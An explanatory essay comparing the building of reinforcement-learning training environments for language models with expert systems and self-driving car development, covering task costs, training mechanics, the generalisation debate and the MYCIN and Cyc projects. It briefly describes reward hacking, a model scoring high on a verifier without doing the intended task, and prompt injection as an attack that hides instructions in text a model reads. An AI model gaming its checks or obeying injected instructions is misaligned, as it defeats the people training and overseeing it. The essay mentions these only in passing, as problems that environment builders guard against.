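# Expert systems and self-driving cars as precedents for scaling AI training environments

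## What are training environments, and what were the two earlier efforts?

A training environment is a simulated setting, such as a copy of a website or an office program, in which a language model practises tasks and an automatic check scores the results. AI laboratories build these settings and buy them from outside companies, hoping that a model with enough practice in simulated offices will be able to work in real ones. Two earlier efforts in artificial intelligence also tried to cover the world piece by piece. In the 1980s, companies wrote down specialists' knowledge as if-then rules and sold the resulting programs as expert systems. Since the 2000s, developers of self-driving cars have been collecting and simulating rare road situations.

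### How a model learns from a task

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, that turns a piece of text into a guess about what comes next. In its first stage of training it learns to predict text, mostly from the internet. That teaches it a great deal about the world but doesn't make it good at seeing a job through. Reinforcement learning comes afterwards. In this kind of training the model attempts tasks, something scores the attempts, and the training procedure strengthens the behaviour behind the high scores. One round goes like this:

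1. The model receives a prompt that sets it an objective.
2. It attempts the task many times over, say 64 or 128 times. The attempts differ because the model picks each word or action partly by chance.
3. A verifier scores each attempt, in the simplest case with a one for success and a zero for failure.
4. The training procedure adjusts the weights slightly, so that what the model did in its better attempts becomes more likely and what it did in its worse ones becomes less likely.

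The model can learn a task without being shown how to do it. It has to find a method that works at least once, and training then uses the scores to reinforce that method.

Barber and Denain collected answers from 18 people at environment start-ups and AI laboratories for a study that the research institute Epoch AI published in January 2026. They trace the current wave to OpenAI's model o1, which learned from maths and coding problems whose answers a program could check. People in the trade use "environment" and "task" loosely. In one example from the study, the *environment* is a working copy of the spreadsheet program Excel. It determines what the model can do (click a cell, type a formula, open a menu) and what each action does. A *task* is one objective inside that copy, with a prompt and a verifier. The prompt might tell the model to turn a raw list of sales into a pivot table (a summary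 that groups rows and adds them up) showing revenue by region. The *verifier* is the program that compares the model's table with a reference answer prepared beforehand.

The same copy of Excel can be used for hundreds of other tasks. A coding environment more often has just one task, which is to fix a particular bug in a saved version of a software project, with a set of tests as the verifier. When a task has no exact answer, a second language model may grade the work using a written scoring guide. The builders of any verifier have to guard against reward hacking, which means earning a high score without doing what the task's author intended.

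A model learns from a task only if some of its attempts succeed and others fail. In the fourth step, GRPO, a common training algorithm, compares attempts at the same task. In its simplest form, it subtracts the group's average score from each attempt's score, and the difference determines the direction and size of the change to the weights. Suppose that 16 of 64 attempts at the pivot table succeed. The average is 0.25, so each success counts for +0.75 and each failure for −0.25, and the model shifts towards whatever the 16 successes had in common. If all 64 attempts succeed or all 64 fail, every score equals the average and every difference is 0. The weights then don't change, and the laboratory has wasted the money it spent running the attempts.

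So difficulty matters a lot to buyers. Several of Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted a pass rate of at least 2 or 3%, or at least one success in 64 or 128 attempts. At a true pass rate of 2%, a batch of 64 attempts has a 73% chance of containing at least one success (1 − 0.98⁶⁴), compared with about 6% at a pass rate of 0.1%. A pass rate of zero may also mean the task is impossible, unless a person has solved it without seeing the answer. One interviewee suggested dropping a task once the model passes it about 70% of the time.

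Tasks therefore become less useful for training as models improve. Shao (2026) reports an estimate from Jerry Wu, whose company Halluminate sells environments for financial work, in *Nine-Person Halluminate Raises $30 Million*. Wu thinks the complexity of the company's environments has to double roughly every six to eight months to keep challenging the best models. This is a seller's estimate that nobody has measured independently, but one would expect the required complexity to rise given how the algorithm works.

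### What the laboratories buy, and at what price

Maths and code came first because their answers are easy to check. Demand has since spread to office work, such as filing expense reports, updating customer records and making slides. Several of Barber and Denain's interviewees said most tasks cost between $200 and $2,000. An especially complex software-engineering task can cost $20,000, though that is rare.

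The environment itself is a separate expense. Kourabi and Patel (2026), in *RL Environments and RL for Science*, report that a copy of a website costs about $20,000 and that OpenAI has bought hundreds. A laboratory can reuse the copy for later models. A faithful copy of a complicated product, such as the workplace chat program Slack, costs far more, and one of Barber and Denain's interviewees mentioned figures around $300,000. These prices are best read as orders of magnitude, because they come from people describing a private market from memory, many of them sellers.

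Mechanize, a start-up that builds software-engineering environments, estimates that a laboratory spends about $2,400 on compute (the processing time used in training) for each task during reinforcement learning, which is more than most tasks cost to buy. A laboratory that saves $1,000 by accepting a shoddy task can therefore waste more than twice that amount training on it. Mechanize sells tasks and so has an interest in this conclusion, but the quality of a cheap task would still matter unless the estimate were several times too high.

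The harder tasks take a lot of professional labour to build. In August 2026 Halluminate released a benchmark of 88 tasks based on anonymised private-equity deals, which practising deal professionals wrote and reviewed. In one task the model must mark up a statement of work, the document that sets out what a contractor will deliver, using 160 files, 21 emails and four sets of meeting notes. The terms of the deal change over time, so the model must find the latest instructions and leave alone the provisions that nobody meant to alter. The best of the seven leading models Halluminate tested averaged 51% across the benchmark, and the company turns failures like these into new environments. *Plato raises $16M to build fake offices* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes another vendor, Plato, that pays people to recreate their own jobs as simulations. Plato checks both the model's result and how the model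 reached it.

Other tasks are made largely automatically. Kourabi and Patel describe SWE-rebench, a collection of coding tasks extracted from GitHub, the site where programmers share code. The extraction process starts with about 450,000 pull requests, which are changes that programmers have proposed to a project. It keeps a change only if it comes with tests, at least one of those tests fails before the change, and all the failing tests pass afterwards without others breaking. After these and some further filters, 21,336 tasks remain, a little under 5% of the starting number. The Chinese laboratory DeepSeek used 24,667 coding tasks from GitHub to train its V3.2 model. At $200 each, the bottom of the range for bought tasks, that many would have cost nearly $5 million.

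Total spending is harder to pin down. The figure that people cite most often comes from The Information, a technology news site, which reported in September 2025 that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year. A discussion is not a purchase, and the newer figures don't settle the matter, because they lump environments together with other training data:

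- Snorkel AI, which sells datasets and environments, had annualised revenue above $350 million in September 2026, against roughly $20 million a year earlier. These are the company's own numbers, as given in CNA's *Snorkel AI valued at $3.5 billion*.
- Mercor, which hires professionals to produce and grade training material, took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, about 91% of it from companies that build large models. 茄子 (2026), in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿*, relays this from The Information.
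- The six largest Chinese laboratories spend about $500 million a year with American data-labelling firms. This one is second-hand, from a Forbes report that EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* summarises.

Prices from China in late 2026 are for recordings of people at work, which are raw material for training, not environments. Industry insiders in 虎嗅网's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026) give prices of 1,000 to 3,000 yuan (about $150 to $440) for a record of what a user did in an application, and around 10,000 yuan (about $1,500) for a workplace recording that includes every operation. They also say that laboratories have begun to test whether such purchases are worthwhile and to blacklist suppliers whose data is a mess.

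Even the billion-dollar figure is small compared with what Anthropic spends on compute. Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, and Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) estimates that at least $5.93 billion of it went on training, research and internal use. If Anthropic did buy environments at a rate of $1 billion a year, they cost about a twelfth as much as the compute for those uses. So money is unlikely to be what limits the laboratories. Barber and Denain's interviewees said that experts are not that hard to find, but that managing them and checking their work gets harder as the number of tasks grows.

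### Expert systems and self-driving programs

An expert system is a program that reaches conclusions by applying if-then rules. A hypothetical rule in a program that checks computer orders might be: *if* the order includes a disk drive, *and* no controller in the order has a free port, *then* add a controller. The builders interviewed people who did the job and turned their answers into hundreds or thousands of such rules, which together make up the rule base. A second part of the program, the inference engine, finds rules whose conditions match the facts of the case, applies one, adds its conclusion to the facts and repeats the search. Adding the controller might trigger another rule about the power supply. The program stops when it reaches an answer or has no more rules that apply. Classic systems did not change their rules during this process, so somebody had to write a new rule when a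 case came up that the existing ones did not cover.

A self-driving program uses data from cameras and other sensors to decide how to steer, brake and accelerate. Ordinary situations are plentiful in everyday traffic, so developers have put much of their effort into unusual ones, like a sofa lying in the lane or a police officer waving cars through a red light. Test cars record their sensor data, and when a safety driver has to take over or the software does something odd, engineers can use the recording to rebuild the scene in a simulator. They can then vary the scene, making the pedestrian step out half a second later or the road wet, and test each new version of the software on the growing collection before it drives on public roads. They also invent scenes that no car has encountered yet and stage some of them on closed tracks. Developers also narrow the problem by limiting a car to an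 operational design domain, meaning the places, weather and hours they designed it for.

Builders of training environments, like those of expert systems and self-driving cars, prepare cases in advance and hope that these cover what the system will meet in the world. Expert-system builders prepared rules, driving developers prepare scenes, and environment builders prepare tasks with verifiers. To teach a model to use banking websites, for example, environment builders lay out paths through the site that account for "almost every conceivable step" and then let the model explore them, according to Kantrowitz (2026) in *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says*.

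## What is the argument from precedent, and what is the reply?

Expert systems disappointed many of the companies that bought them, and self-driving cars arrived years later than their developers had promised. In the argument from precedent, critics of training environments expect the same trouble because laboratories are again preparing cases one at a time. One reply is that a model learns from its cases, which a rule base never did. Another is that laboratories can now afford to prepare cases on a scale nobody could attempt in the 1980s.

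### Why so much preparation looks like a bad sign

In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025) builds on a blog post by the AI researcher Beren Millidge, quoting his remark that laboratories spend billions of dollars having doctors and other experts write questions and example answers. Millidge likens this to a large-scale repeat of the expert-systems era, except that the experts now work through examples instead of stating rules, and the model then learns their methods through training.

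The need for so much expert material makes Millidge expect human-level AI slightly later than he did before, because a system that could learn as people do wouldn't need it. He also doubts that anyone could afford to cover every human skill this way, or that the result would suddenly become much smarter than people.

The comparison matters more if expert material has played a large part in recent progress, and Tom Reed, a former researcher at the think tank GovAI, thinks it has. Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, cites Millidge and Anson Ho of Epoch AI for the view that models get more out of each unit of compute mainly because their data has improved. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* also warns that the usual name for such gains, "algorithmic progress", covers better data as well as better algorithms. If much of the gain comes from data made for particular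 skills, a rising score in financial modelling is weak evidence that models are improving at skills for which nobody has made such data.

Patel argues that spending money to teach models Excel in advance is pointless if they will soon learn on the job, as a new employee does. If they won't, he argues, AI that can do nearly all office work isn't close. His example is a biologist who looks at slides and decides whether a dot is a macrophage (a type of immune cell) or only resembles one. An AI researcher at the same dinner said that training a model to do this would be easy. Patel replied that the training would have to suit the way this laboratory prepares its slides, and that the biologist makes many such small judgements. Somebody would have to build a separate training process for each, while a person learns them from experience and a few corrections.

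The dilemma leaves out intermediate cases. A laboratory that expected models to learn on the job in three years would still buy a $20,000 copy of a website if the copy paid for itself in one. Patel accepts part of this, since he thinks it makes sense to train a model once to use browsers and other common tools. But he notes that to automate AI research, a laboratory doesn't need a model that makes PowerPoint slides. He takes the fact that laboratories buy such tasks as a sign that they expect poor generalisation, though they may simply want to sell a product that makes slides.

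On-the-job learning may also develop gradually. The blog post *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning* collects responses to an earlier essay by Patel. One respondent, the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt, thinks that people at work also learn by noticing what went well and adjusting, much as in reinforcement learning. Models are worse at judging their own work and learn less from each attempt, but he thinks both are differences of degree and are shrinking. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the forecast *AI 2027*, describes a stopgap in which a laboratory retrains its model every week, and later every day, partly on data from real jobs.

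The difference of degree is very large, though. Patel estimates in *The data black hole at the center of AI* (2026) that a person hears and reads about 200 million words by adulthood, while a leading model trains on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words). That is roughly 100,000 to a million times as much.

Larger models do learn more from the same text, but by a standard formula that effect is far too small to close the gap. The formula, from the Chinchilla study of how training scales, gives a model's error in predicting text as

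E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where N is the number of weights, D is the amount of training text, and the other letters are constants that the researchers estimated from experiments. Making N infinitely large removes only the middle term. For a model whose builders had balanced N and D to get the most from their compute, the saving in data at the same error would be a factor of (1 + β/α)^(1/β). With the study's values of about 0.34 for α and 0.28 for β, that comes to roughly 8.5, which Patel rounds to ten. The formula concerns text prediction and not practice in environments, but it gives little reason to hope that size alone will produce a model that learns from a handful of examples.

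### Four premises

So far this is an analogy plus a suspicion about what the spending reveals. The argument from precedent is easier to test as four separate premises:

1. Preparing a case is costly.
2. Prepared cases need continual upkeep, because software, working practices and the models themselves change.
3. Rare cases make up much of the work.
4. Preparation for one case helps little with others.

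If all four are true, developers can cover the common part of a job and still face a long and expensive struggle with the rest.

The conclusion depends on the premise that preparing one case helps little with others. Suppose an occupation has a million kinds of case, each of which costs $2,000 to prepare. If preparing one case does nothing for any other, full coverage costs $2 billion. If a fifth of the cases go out of date each year, upkeep adds $400 million a year. But if each prepared case also teaches the model to handle 99 others, the builders need only 10,000 cases, which cost $20 million to prepare and $4 million a year to keep up to date. Both costs fall by 99%, even though the cost per case, the rate at which cases go out of date and the variety of the work are unchanged.

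Classic expert systems were close to the expensive end of this range. A rule about disk controllers did nothing for an order that didn't match its conditions. A model can at least attempt a task that nobody prepared it for, so it may not belong at the same end.

A builder might also be able to cover the occupation without any transfer. If it had 1,000 kinds of case instead of a million, covering them all would cost $2 million. Even the $2 billion needed to cover a million might be feasible for a large occupation.

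There are therefore two replies. Some people argue that preparing for one case helps more with other cases than the precedents suggest. Others accept that it helps little, at least for today's models, but claim that laboratories can afford to produce cases in bulk.

### Can laboratories simply pay for coverage?

The case for producing training environments in bulk starts from a cycle that AI laboratories already run. A laboratory finds a valuable skill that its model lacks, builds or buys tasks that teach the skill, adds them to the next training run and looks for the next gap. The cycle does not require a model to learn as efficiently as a person. Those who give this reply think it might automate most jobs within a decade or so, even if it never produced human-like intelligence. AI systems could also take over more of the cycle over time, since much of the work of building an environment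 is programming.

Although Patel is sceptical about generalisation, his later essay explains why such wasteful training can be worth the money. It would make little sense to employ a person who needed thousands of practice tasks to learn to polish a Word document, but an AI company pays for the practice once and can use the resulting skill in billions of sessions. If 10,000 tasks cost $2,000 each, and the compute to train on each one costs another $2,400, as Mechanize estimates, the total is $44 million, or about 4 cents a session if customers use the skills a billion times. The cost per use is much higher for the biologist's slides. A hundred tasks made for one laboratory would cost $440,000, or $88 per use if the laboratory used the skill 5,000 times.

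So bulk production is affordable where many customers need the same thing. Redwood Research's *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up* (2025) calculates that $1 billion buys a million environments at $1,000 each, or 100,000 at $10,000. Builders can also make many similar environments in one batch, which spreads the labour cost. Reed, drawing on Mechanize's description of its work, describes one engineer spending a week on each environment to fix one observed failure in a model, which he finds absurdly piecemeal. But at that pace, a large but not impossible workforce of about 2,000 engineers could build 100,000 environments in a year.

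Covering the whole economy would take much more. If each of 1,000 occupations needed 25,000 tasks, about as many as DeepSeek took from GitHub for its V3.2 model, buying them at $200 to $2,000 each would cost $5 billion to $50 billion. Training on each task once would add $60 billion at Mechanize's rate, though Redwood Research's guess for the compute is much lower, at $10 to $1,000 a task. The industry could perhaps afford this over several years. But DeepSeek's tasks didn't enable V3.2 to replace a programmer, so the true number per occupation could be many times higher. Redwood Research also points out that environments can become obsolete.

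Help from AI would lower the cost. In 2025 Redwood Research guessed that models might be about three years away from building good environments mostly on their own, and expected them to become increasingly useful as assistants before then. It did not expect better environments to speed up AI progress beyond the existing trend, because similar improvements had already contributed to that trend.

Companies may also struggle to hire the right people, even with enough money. Peter McIntyre, who runs the environment company Trajectory Labs, gives an example in Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*. His company builds tasks that train models to resist prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in text the model reads. Few people are good enough at such attacks to write the tasks. He warns that companies that try to expand too fast will "just produce slop".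 Barber and Denain's interviewees had less trouble finding experts than managing them. Both accounts could be right, because some experts, such as accountants, are much easier to find than people skilled at attacking AI systems.

The hardest problem for bulk production is work that rarely repeats. Patel thinks the share of such work varies a lot between jobs, and that software engineers face unfamiliar problems daily. He would bet on more demand for human software engineers in 2028 than in 2026, partly because AI will make them more productive. Andrej Karpathy, who used to lead AI work at Tesla, has a similar difficulty in mind when he compares AI agents with self-driving cars.

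### Will preparation stay so narrow?

The more ambitious reply is that a model trained on enough varied tasks picks up general habits, such as checking its own work and trying another route when the first one fails. Each new skill would then take less training than the last, until a few examples were enough. Mechanize expects this kind of transfer at sufficient scale. A laboratory that expected it would also buy many environments, which is another reason not to read the purchases as an admission that models generalise badly.

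In *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), the research group Forethought accepts that trained networks generalise poorly, but distinguishes a network from the algorithm that trained it. The AlphaZero algorithm, for example, can train one network to play chess and another to play Go, even though the chess network is no use at Go. The group expects AI systems to become good enough at AI research to invent an algorithm that learns as efficiently as a person. A model could then learn a job from no more examples than a person needs, which would greatly weaken the premise that preparation is narrow.

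Forethought thinks the necessary records could be collected quickly. If 1,000 people in an occupation recorded their work for four months, a model would have more than 300 years of experience to learn from. The group guesses that in competitive industries AI would learn to do most work within a year of the research breakthrough. Companies might refuse to share their data, but Forethought expects AI developers to offer a high enough price, or to train a model that only the company supplying the data may use.

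The breakthrough would come from what Forethought calls a software intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve AI software and each improvement speeds up the next. Forethought sees two main ways a lack of data would slow it. Laboratories could no longer copy skills from human experts once models had surpassed those experts. And when AI systems invented a new technique, later models would not have a large body of human tutorials and code to learn it from.

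Forethought replies that these handicaps apply about equally at every stage. In its example, two successive advances would take four months and one month without a data shortage, and six months and a month and a half with one. Progress is slower but still accelerates. This depends on the handicap staying roughly constant. If the shortage made the second advance take six times as long, instead of one and a half times, that advance would also take six months and progress would not accelerate. Forethought would be surprised if data problems more than doubled the length of the explosion.

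Reed objects that efficient learning doesn't help where there is nothing to learn from. GitHub records programmers' work change by change, but there is no similar record of how people close a funding round or negotiate with an armed group. Most of what exists is description and advice, and he compares learning from it to training AlphaZero on chess commentary instead of games. He also doubts that AI researchers confined to a data centre could tell which learning algorithm works on real problems. Forethought proposes developing the algorithm on some digital tasks, then testing it on very different ones, such as specialised accounting software, and on a few real-world tasks. This is a reasonable way to test an algorithm, but it doesn't supply the missing records of how people do such work.

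Collecting those records could be slow even if everyone cooperated. Reed told Transformer that if every employee of the chipmaker TSMC wore a camera and narrated the job, developers would first need months of recordings, and their first attempt to use them would fail. The same article cites Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor's case study of self-driving, which says the technology has taken decades because safety and practical constraints limit how fast developers can go through each round of learning. AlphaZero, by contrast, mastered chess in four hours because it could play against itself at enormous speed.

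Forethought's argument also starts from AI systems that match human AI researchers, which the laboratories don't yet have. Forethought concedes that getting there could be slow. Designing experiments and judging which ideas are promising produce far less usable data than writing code does, and reinforcement learning still seems to generalise only to a limited extent. If that continues, laboratories may have to build environments for most parts of AI research before they can automate it, as with other occupations. AI research would be unusually convenient to cover this way, because the laboratories already employ its experts and can watch their models fail at real research every day.

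## Why was expertise so hard to put into rules?

Forethought hopes to collect expertise by recording people at work. The builders of expert systems instead questioned specialists, and soon found that the specialists often couldn't explain how they reached their answers. Turning what people knew into a form a program could use was so slow and expensive that the builders called it the knowledge-acquisition bottleneck.

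### Where the bottleneck appeared

Feigenbaum (1977), in *The Art of Artificial Intelligence*, looks back on a decade of such work by his group at Stanford University. The group's first program, DENDRAL, works out a molecule's structure from laboratory measurements, mainly those of a mass spectrometer, an instrument that breaks molecules into fragments. In the earliest version, the chemistry was part of the program code. *Knowledge Engineering*, a chapter in Bruce Buchanan and Edward Shortliffe's 1984 book on a later Stanford program, MYCIN, gives the example of carbon's atomic weight, 12, which was stored in a function that a programmer had to edit whenever a new element came up. The group moved such facts into tables and then wrote much of the chemistry as if-then rules, which made knowledge easier to add. Somebody still had to get the knowledge from the chemists, and by 1970 the group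 was already calling that a bottleneck.

DENDRAL's skill came mostly from what chemists had told its builders and very little from clever reasoning methods. In one analysis, the rules about mass spectrometry alone would have left more than 1.25 million possible structures. When the builders added a simple theory of a second kind of measurement, nuclear magnetic resonance, only the correct structure remained.

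The knowledge was also narrow. When working from instrument data, DENDRAL matched expert chemists only on the few families of molecules that its chemist collaborators cared about and had supplied rules for. Feigenbaum and his colleagues weren't surprised, since they thought human expertise hardly transfers either. A chess master, for example, is unlikely to be an expert in algebra. But this narrowness meant every new speciality needed its own round of interviews.

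### How a rule got into MYCIN

MYCIN advised doctors on which bacteria were probably causing an infection and which antibiotics to give. Shortliffe, then a medical student, began building it around 1972 with Buchanan and two physicians, Stanley Cohen and Stanton Axline. The program worked backwards from a question such as "which organism is this?" It looked for rules that could answer it, then tried to find out whether their conditions held by applying other rules or asking the doctor.

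Under one rule, number 200, there is "strongly suggestive evidence" that an organism belongs to the group called *Bacteroides* if it meets five conditions: it came from the blood, is gram-negative (a result of a standard staining test), is rod-shaped, grows without oxygen and probably entered the body through the gut. The person entering the rule typed four conditions in near-English and rated the conclusion 9 out of 10. The program translated this into its own code, splitting "gram negative rod" into separate conditions for stain and shape, and printed the rule back for approval. It stored the rating as a certainty factor of 0.9. A certainty factor is an expert's rough judgement of how much the conditions should strengthen belief in the conclusion, and the builders were clear that it isn't a probability.

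Typing in a rule was the easy part. Most of the work lay in a cycle that the specialist and the knowledge engineer, the person who turned the specialist's answers into rules, repeated over and over:

1. The specialist tells the engineer which rules to add or change.
2. The engineer edits the rule base.
3. The engineer reruns old cases to see whether the change has broken anything.
4. If it has, the two discuss the problem and go back to the first step.
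5. If it hasn't, the specialist tries new cases until one goes wrong.
6. They stop once a substantial number of new cases have gone well, and otherwise begin again.

To find the faulty rule, the specialist could ask the program for its reasons. In one example, a user asks why it had not considered streptococcus. The program prints the rule that could have suggested streptococcus and shows that it did not apply because it required a round organism and this one was a rod. A specialist who disagreed then knew which rule to look at. *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments*, another chapter of the 1984 book, adds that Shortliffe could quickly produce a working program showing Cohen and Axline the consequences of the rules they had stated at each meeting. This kept them interested and led the team to design the program around problems that had come up in practice.

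The cycle was still slow, and the builders considered this one of the main problems in making an expert system. In the early years they also spent much of their time rewriting the program so that it could use new kinds of knowledge the physicians had suggested. The rule base did become good. When a panel of experts reviewed MYCIN's decisions, a majority judged them the same as their own or just as good in 90% of the cases. But the team retired the rule base in 1978, about six years after the work began, without ever testing it on hospital wards.

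Elicitation was sometimes faster. Feigenbaum also describes PUFF, a program that interprets breathing tests. Its builders kept MYCIN's inference engine but replaced the rules about infections with 55 new ones, written from 100 carefully chosen cases. This took less than 50 hours of a lung specialist's time and less than 10 person-weeks of engineering, or at most about eight hours of combined work per rule. On 150 other cases, the program and the specialist agreed roughly 90 to 100% of the time, depending on the disease and on how close a match the builders required.

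PUFF had a small job with a limited set of possible answers. *Major Lessons from This Work*, the last chapter of the MYCIN book, recommends the method for such problems, where the builders can list the possible conclusions in advance and a fairly small vocabulary covers every case. By the mid-1980s many people expected much more of it. In *Expert Systems*, Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986) compared these "unrealistic expectations" with actual projects and proposed guidelines for choosing suitable projects.

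### What made it slow

Much of the difficulty came from knowledge that specialists use without noticing. An expert, Feigenbaum writes, "knows more than he is aware of knowing", which is why doctors and scientists train as apprentices and don't just read textbooks. He found that this knowledge came out when an expert worked through many very specific problems while somebody analysed each step. The specialist who supplied PUFF's rules was sometimes surprised and sometimes frustrated when they led logically to a wrong diagnosis. Specialists found it much easier to correct a case than to state a complete rule. The experts Millidge describes write example answers for AI laboratories, so they are doing the part of the job that experts have found easier.

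Medical experts also disagreed strongly about how to formulate what they knew, according to *Major Lessons from This Work*. Certainty factors made these disagreements less of a problem, because the program's advice turned out not to depend on their exact values. Experts didn't have to choose between 0.7 and 0.8, because four or five degrees of strength were enough. Feigenbaum suggests that getting experts to agree might sometimes be worth more than the finished program.

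Rules affected each other more than the builders had expected. They had assumed that an expert could write a new rule without looking at the existing ones, and the certainty factors show why this failed. When two rules supported the same conclusion with strengths *x* and *y*, MYCIN combined them as

x + y(1 − x)

and it ignored any conclusion whose total was too low, with the cut-off at 0.2. Two rules that each pointed to streptococcus with a strength of 0.1 gave 0.19, so the program left streptococcus out. A third rule of the same strength raised the total to 0.27 and put it on the list. A physician adding that third rule might have meant to record a faint hint, and instead changed the program's advice. With 44 such rules the total would reach 0.99, as if the evidence were overwhelming. The formula also treats every rule as separate evidence, although two signs of infection, such as a fever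 and a high white cell count, often have the same cause. Physicians and engineers had to look for these overlaps and adjust the rules by hand.

The engineer and the expert also had to learn some of each other's trade. Specialists use a simplified vocabulary when they explain their work to a novice, and it is rarely good enough for a program that has to perform at expert level. The engineer therefore had to learn enough medicine to ask useful questions, and the two had to decide together which concepts the rules would use. *Knowledge Engineering* calls this early stage the hardest. Experts sometimes needed to know how the program would use a rule before they could write it properly. The builders later admitted that they had underestimated the intellectual effort and how much an expert had to know about the whole system.

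Even a correct rule could leave out most of what the specialist understood. MYCIN treated all its rules as links between evidence and conclusions, whether they recorded a coincidence (left-handed patients at one hospital had more infections of a certain kind), a cause (the drug streptomycin can produce deafness) or a definition. William Clancey's *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System* argues that such a system would be easier to understand and modify if its builders also wrote down the structure, strategy and justification behind the rules. Some of the missing knowledge was too obvious for a physician to mention. MYCIN's builders had to add a rule that a male patient isn't pregnant to stop the program from asking pointless questions.

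### Tools, and rules learned from data

The builders tried to speed up the cycle with software. One program looked for rules that contradicted or duplicated each other. Another counted how often each rule applied and found some that never did. Some of these unused rules contained mistakes, but others covered very unusual patients who weren't in the test cases. The builders kept the rules for unusual patients because they thought much of a specialist's expertise consisted of such rules.

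The most ambitious tool was TEIRESIAS, which Randall Davis wrote for his doctorate. It was supposed to let a physician correct MYCIN without an engineer. When the physician disagreed with a diagnosis, TEIRESIAS led him back through the reasoning to the faulty step, helped him change or add a rule, and ran the case again. It also used patterns in the existing rules to suggest what a new one might be missing. For instance, if most rules about an organism mentioned the site of infection, it could point out that a new rule didn't. According to Davis's *Interactive Transfer of Expertise* (1979), the tool had to start with explanations because an expert can't tell what to add without first seeing what the program already contains.

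The MYCIN team considered the TEIRESIAS experiment a great success and put much of the tool into EMYCIN, their general kit for building expert systems. But the infectious-disease specialists never routinely used the whole of TEIRESIAS. The team found it easier to build tools for engineers than for experts.

Another approach was to learn the rules from data instead of interviewing experts. Feigenbaum's group built Meta-DENDRAL to do this for mass spectrometry. Chemists gave it measurements from molecules whose structures they already knew. It first listed the ways each molecule could have broken apart to produce each measurement. Then it searched for rules, starting from the most general one (in effect, "anything can break off from anything") and adding conditions as long as the evidence supported them. It discarded any rule that became so specific that it fitted too few molecules. Finally,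 it tested the remaining rules against counterexamples, merged those based on the same evidence and removed duplicates.

In some tests, Meta-DENDRAL reproduced rules that the group had earlier drawn out of its chemists. It also found rules for a family of complex ringed molecules whose behaviour chemists had not fully worked out. Experts judged the new rules excellent, and a major chemistry journal published them in 1976.

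People had still done much of the work beforehand by choosing how to describe molecules, fixing the form a rule could take and supplying examples with known answers. *Knowledge Engineering* makes the general point that learning from records can bypass the hard early stage only if the records already describe cases in terms good enough for solving the problem. Training environments go further than Meta-DENDRAL because nobody has to specify what form the model's knowledge should take. This removes much of the trouble with expertise that people can't put into words. Disagreement among specialists is harder to avoid, since somebody must still decide which answers count as right.

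### Cyc and common sense

Douglas Lenat, who had worked in the same Stanford group, thought that expert systems needed general knowledge before specialist knowledge. In 1984 he and Mary Shepherd began Cyc, a project to write down ordinary knowledge of the world, such as the fact that an object can't be in two places at once. Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd (1985), in *CYC*, argue that one large store of such knowledge would make programs less brittle, because they could fall back on it in unexpected cases, and that adding new knowledge would get easier as the store grew.

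Lenat and colleagues based the second claim on an existing habit among builders of expert systems, who often copied a similar rule and edited it because this was quicker than writing a new one from nothing. A couple of hundred rules rarely include a good match, but a very large number usually would. They also expected analogies to do some of the editing. For example, the store might already treat medicine as a kind of warfare, with bacteria as enemy soldiers and drugs as weapons. If it also contained a rule about sending infiltrators to undermine the enemy, the program could propose a medical counterpart and make most of the substitutions itself. Each entry would then help with adding others, which had never happened in classic expert systems.

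Lenat and colleagues give an example of how much judgement a single entry could require. An encyclopedia article says that grebes, a family of water birds, have small wings. That could mean small compared with a metre stick, with the wings of other water birds or with the grebe's other body parts, and Lenat and colleagues distinguish six readings in all. The right one was that a grebe's wings are smaller, relative to its body, than a typical water bird's. Readers work this out without noticing, but the person entering the fact in Cyc had to choose among the readings.

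The plan in 1985 was to build the store of knowledge over about a decade. Lenat (1995) recalls that once the store reached a critical mass, the program was meant to gather further knowledge by reading and machine learning, starting in the mid-1990s. He also writes that he and Shepherd began "knowing we had little chance of success" but saw no alternative.

Liu's *Cyc* puts the project's eventual totals at 30 million rules, $200 million and 2,000 person-years over 40 years. That is about $7 and eight minutes of labour per rule, compared with up to eight hours per rule for PUFF. The totals don't show whether the time fell because entry got easier as the store of rules grew, as Lenat had predicted, or because most of Cyc's entries were much simpler than a diagnostic rule.

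Cyc did find some practical uses. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) describes a new company, Lucid, that was using it at the Cleveland Clinic to find patients for medical studies. A doctor could type a request like "Find patients with bacteria after a pericardial window" (an operation to drain fluid from around the heart), and the program was supposed to give its reasons for picking each patient. Lucid was also working with banks. But even after people had spent three decades entering general knowledge into Cyc, they had to add new information and build a new interface for the clinic's project.

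Liu concludes that Cyc failed and that there is no evidence it achieved general intelligence, a lack of evidence made worse by the secrecy of the company behind it. In a passage that Tsai (2025) reproduces in *Obituary for Cyc*, Liu says that Lenat repeatedly predicted an imminent breakthrough that never came. Others still defend the aim. Wolfram (2023), in *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World*, agrees with Lenat that anything worth calling AI needs a lot of built-in knowledge of the world, and treats the best way to encode and use it as a separate question. In *A Community-driven vision for a new Knowledge Resource for AI*, Chaudhri, Baru and colleagues (2025), a group of 32 researchers, still want a comprehensive store of knowledge that many AI systems could use. These views are compatible with Liu's, because a store of knowledge can be useful even if it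 never starts to learn for itself.

Lack of money doesn't explain the outcome very well. Cyc's whole budget was a fifth of what Anthropic reportedly discussed spending on environments in a single year, but it paid for 30 million rules, and the learning that was supposed to follow still didn't happen. This should worry anyone who expects general ability to appear once a collection of prepared cases gets big enough. The comparison with training environments is weaker on another point. Lenat believed a program needed a large hand-built store of knowledge before it could learn much by reading, but language models have since picked up a good deal of common sense from ordinary text without one. A laboratory buying environments today therefore starts with the ability Cyc's builders were waiting for.

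## Is it easier to check work than to write down how it is done?

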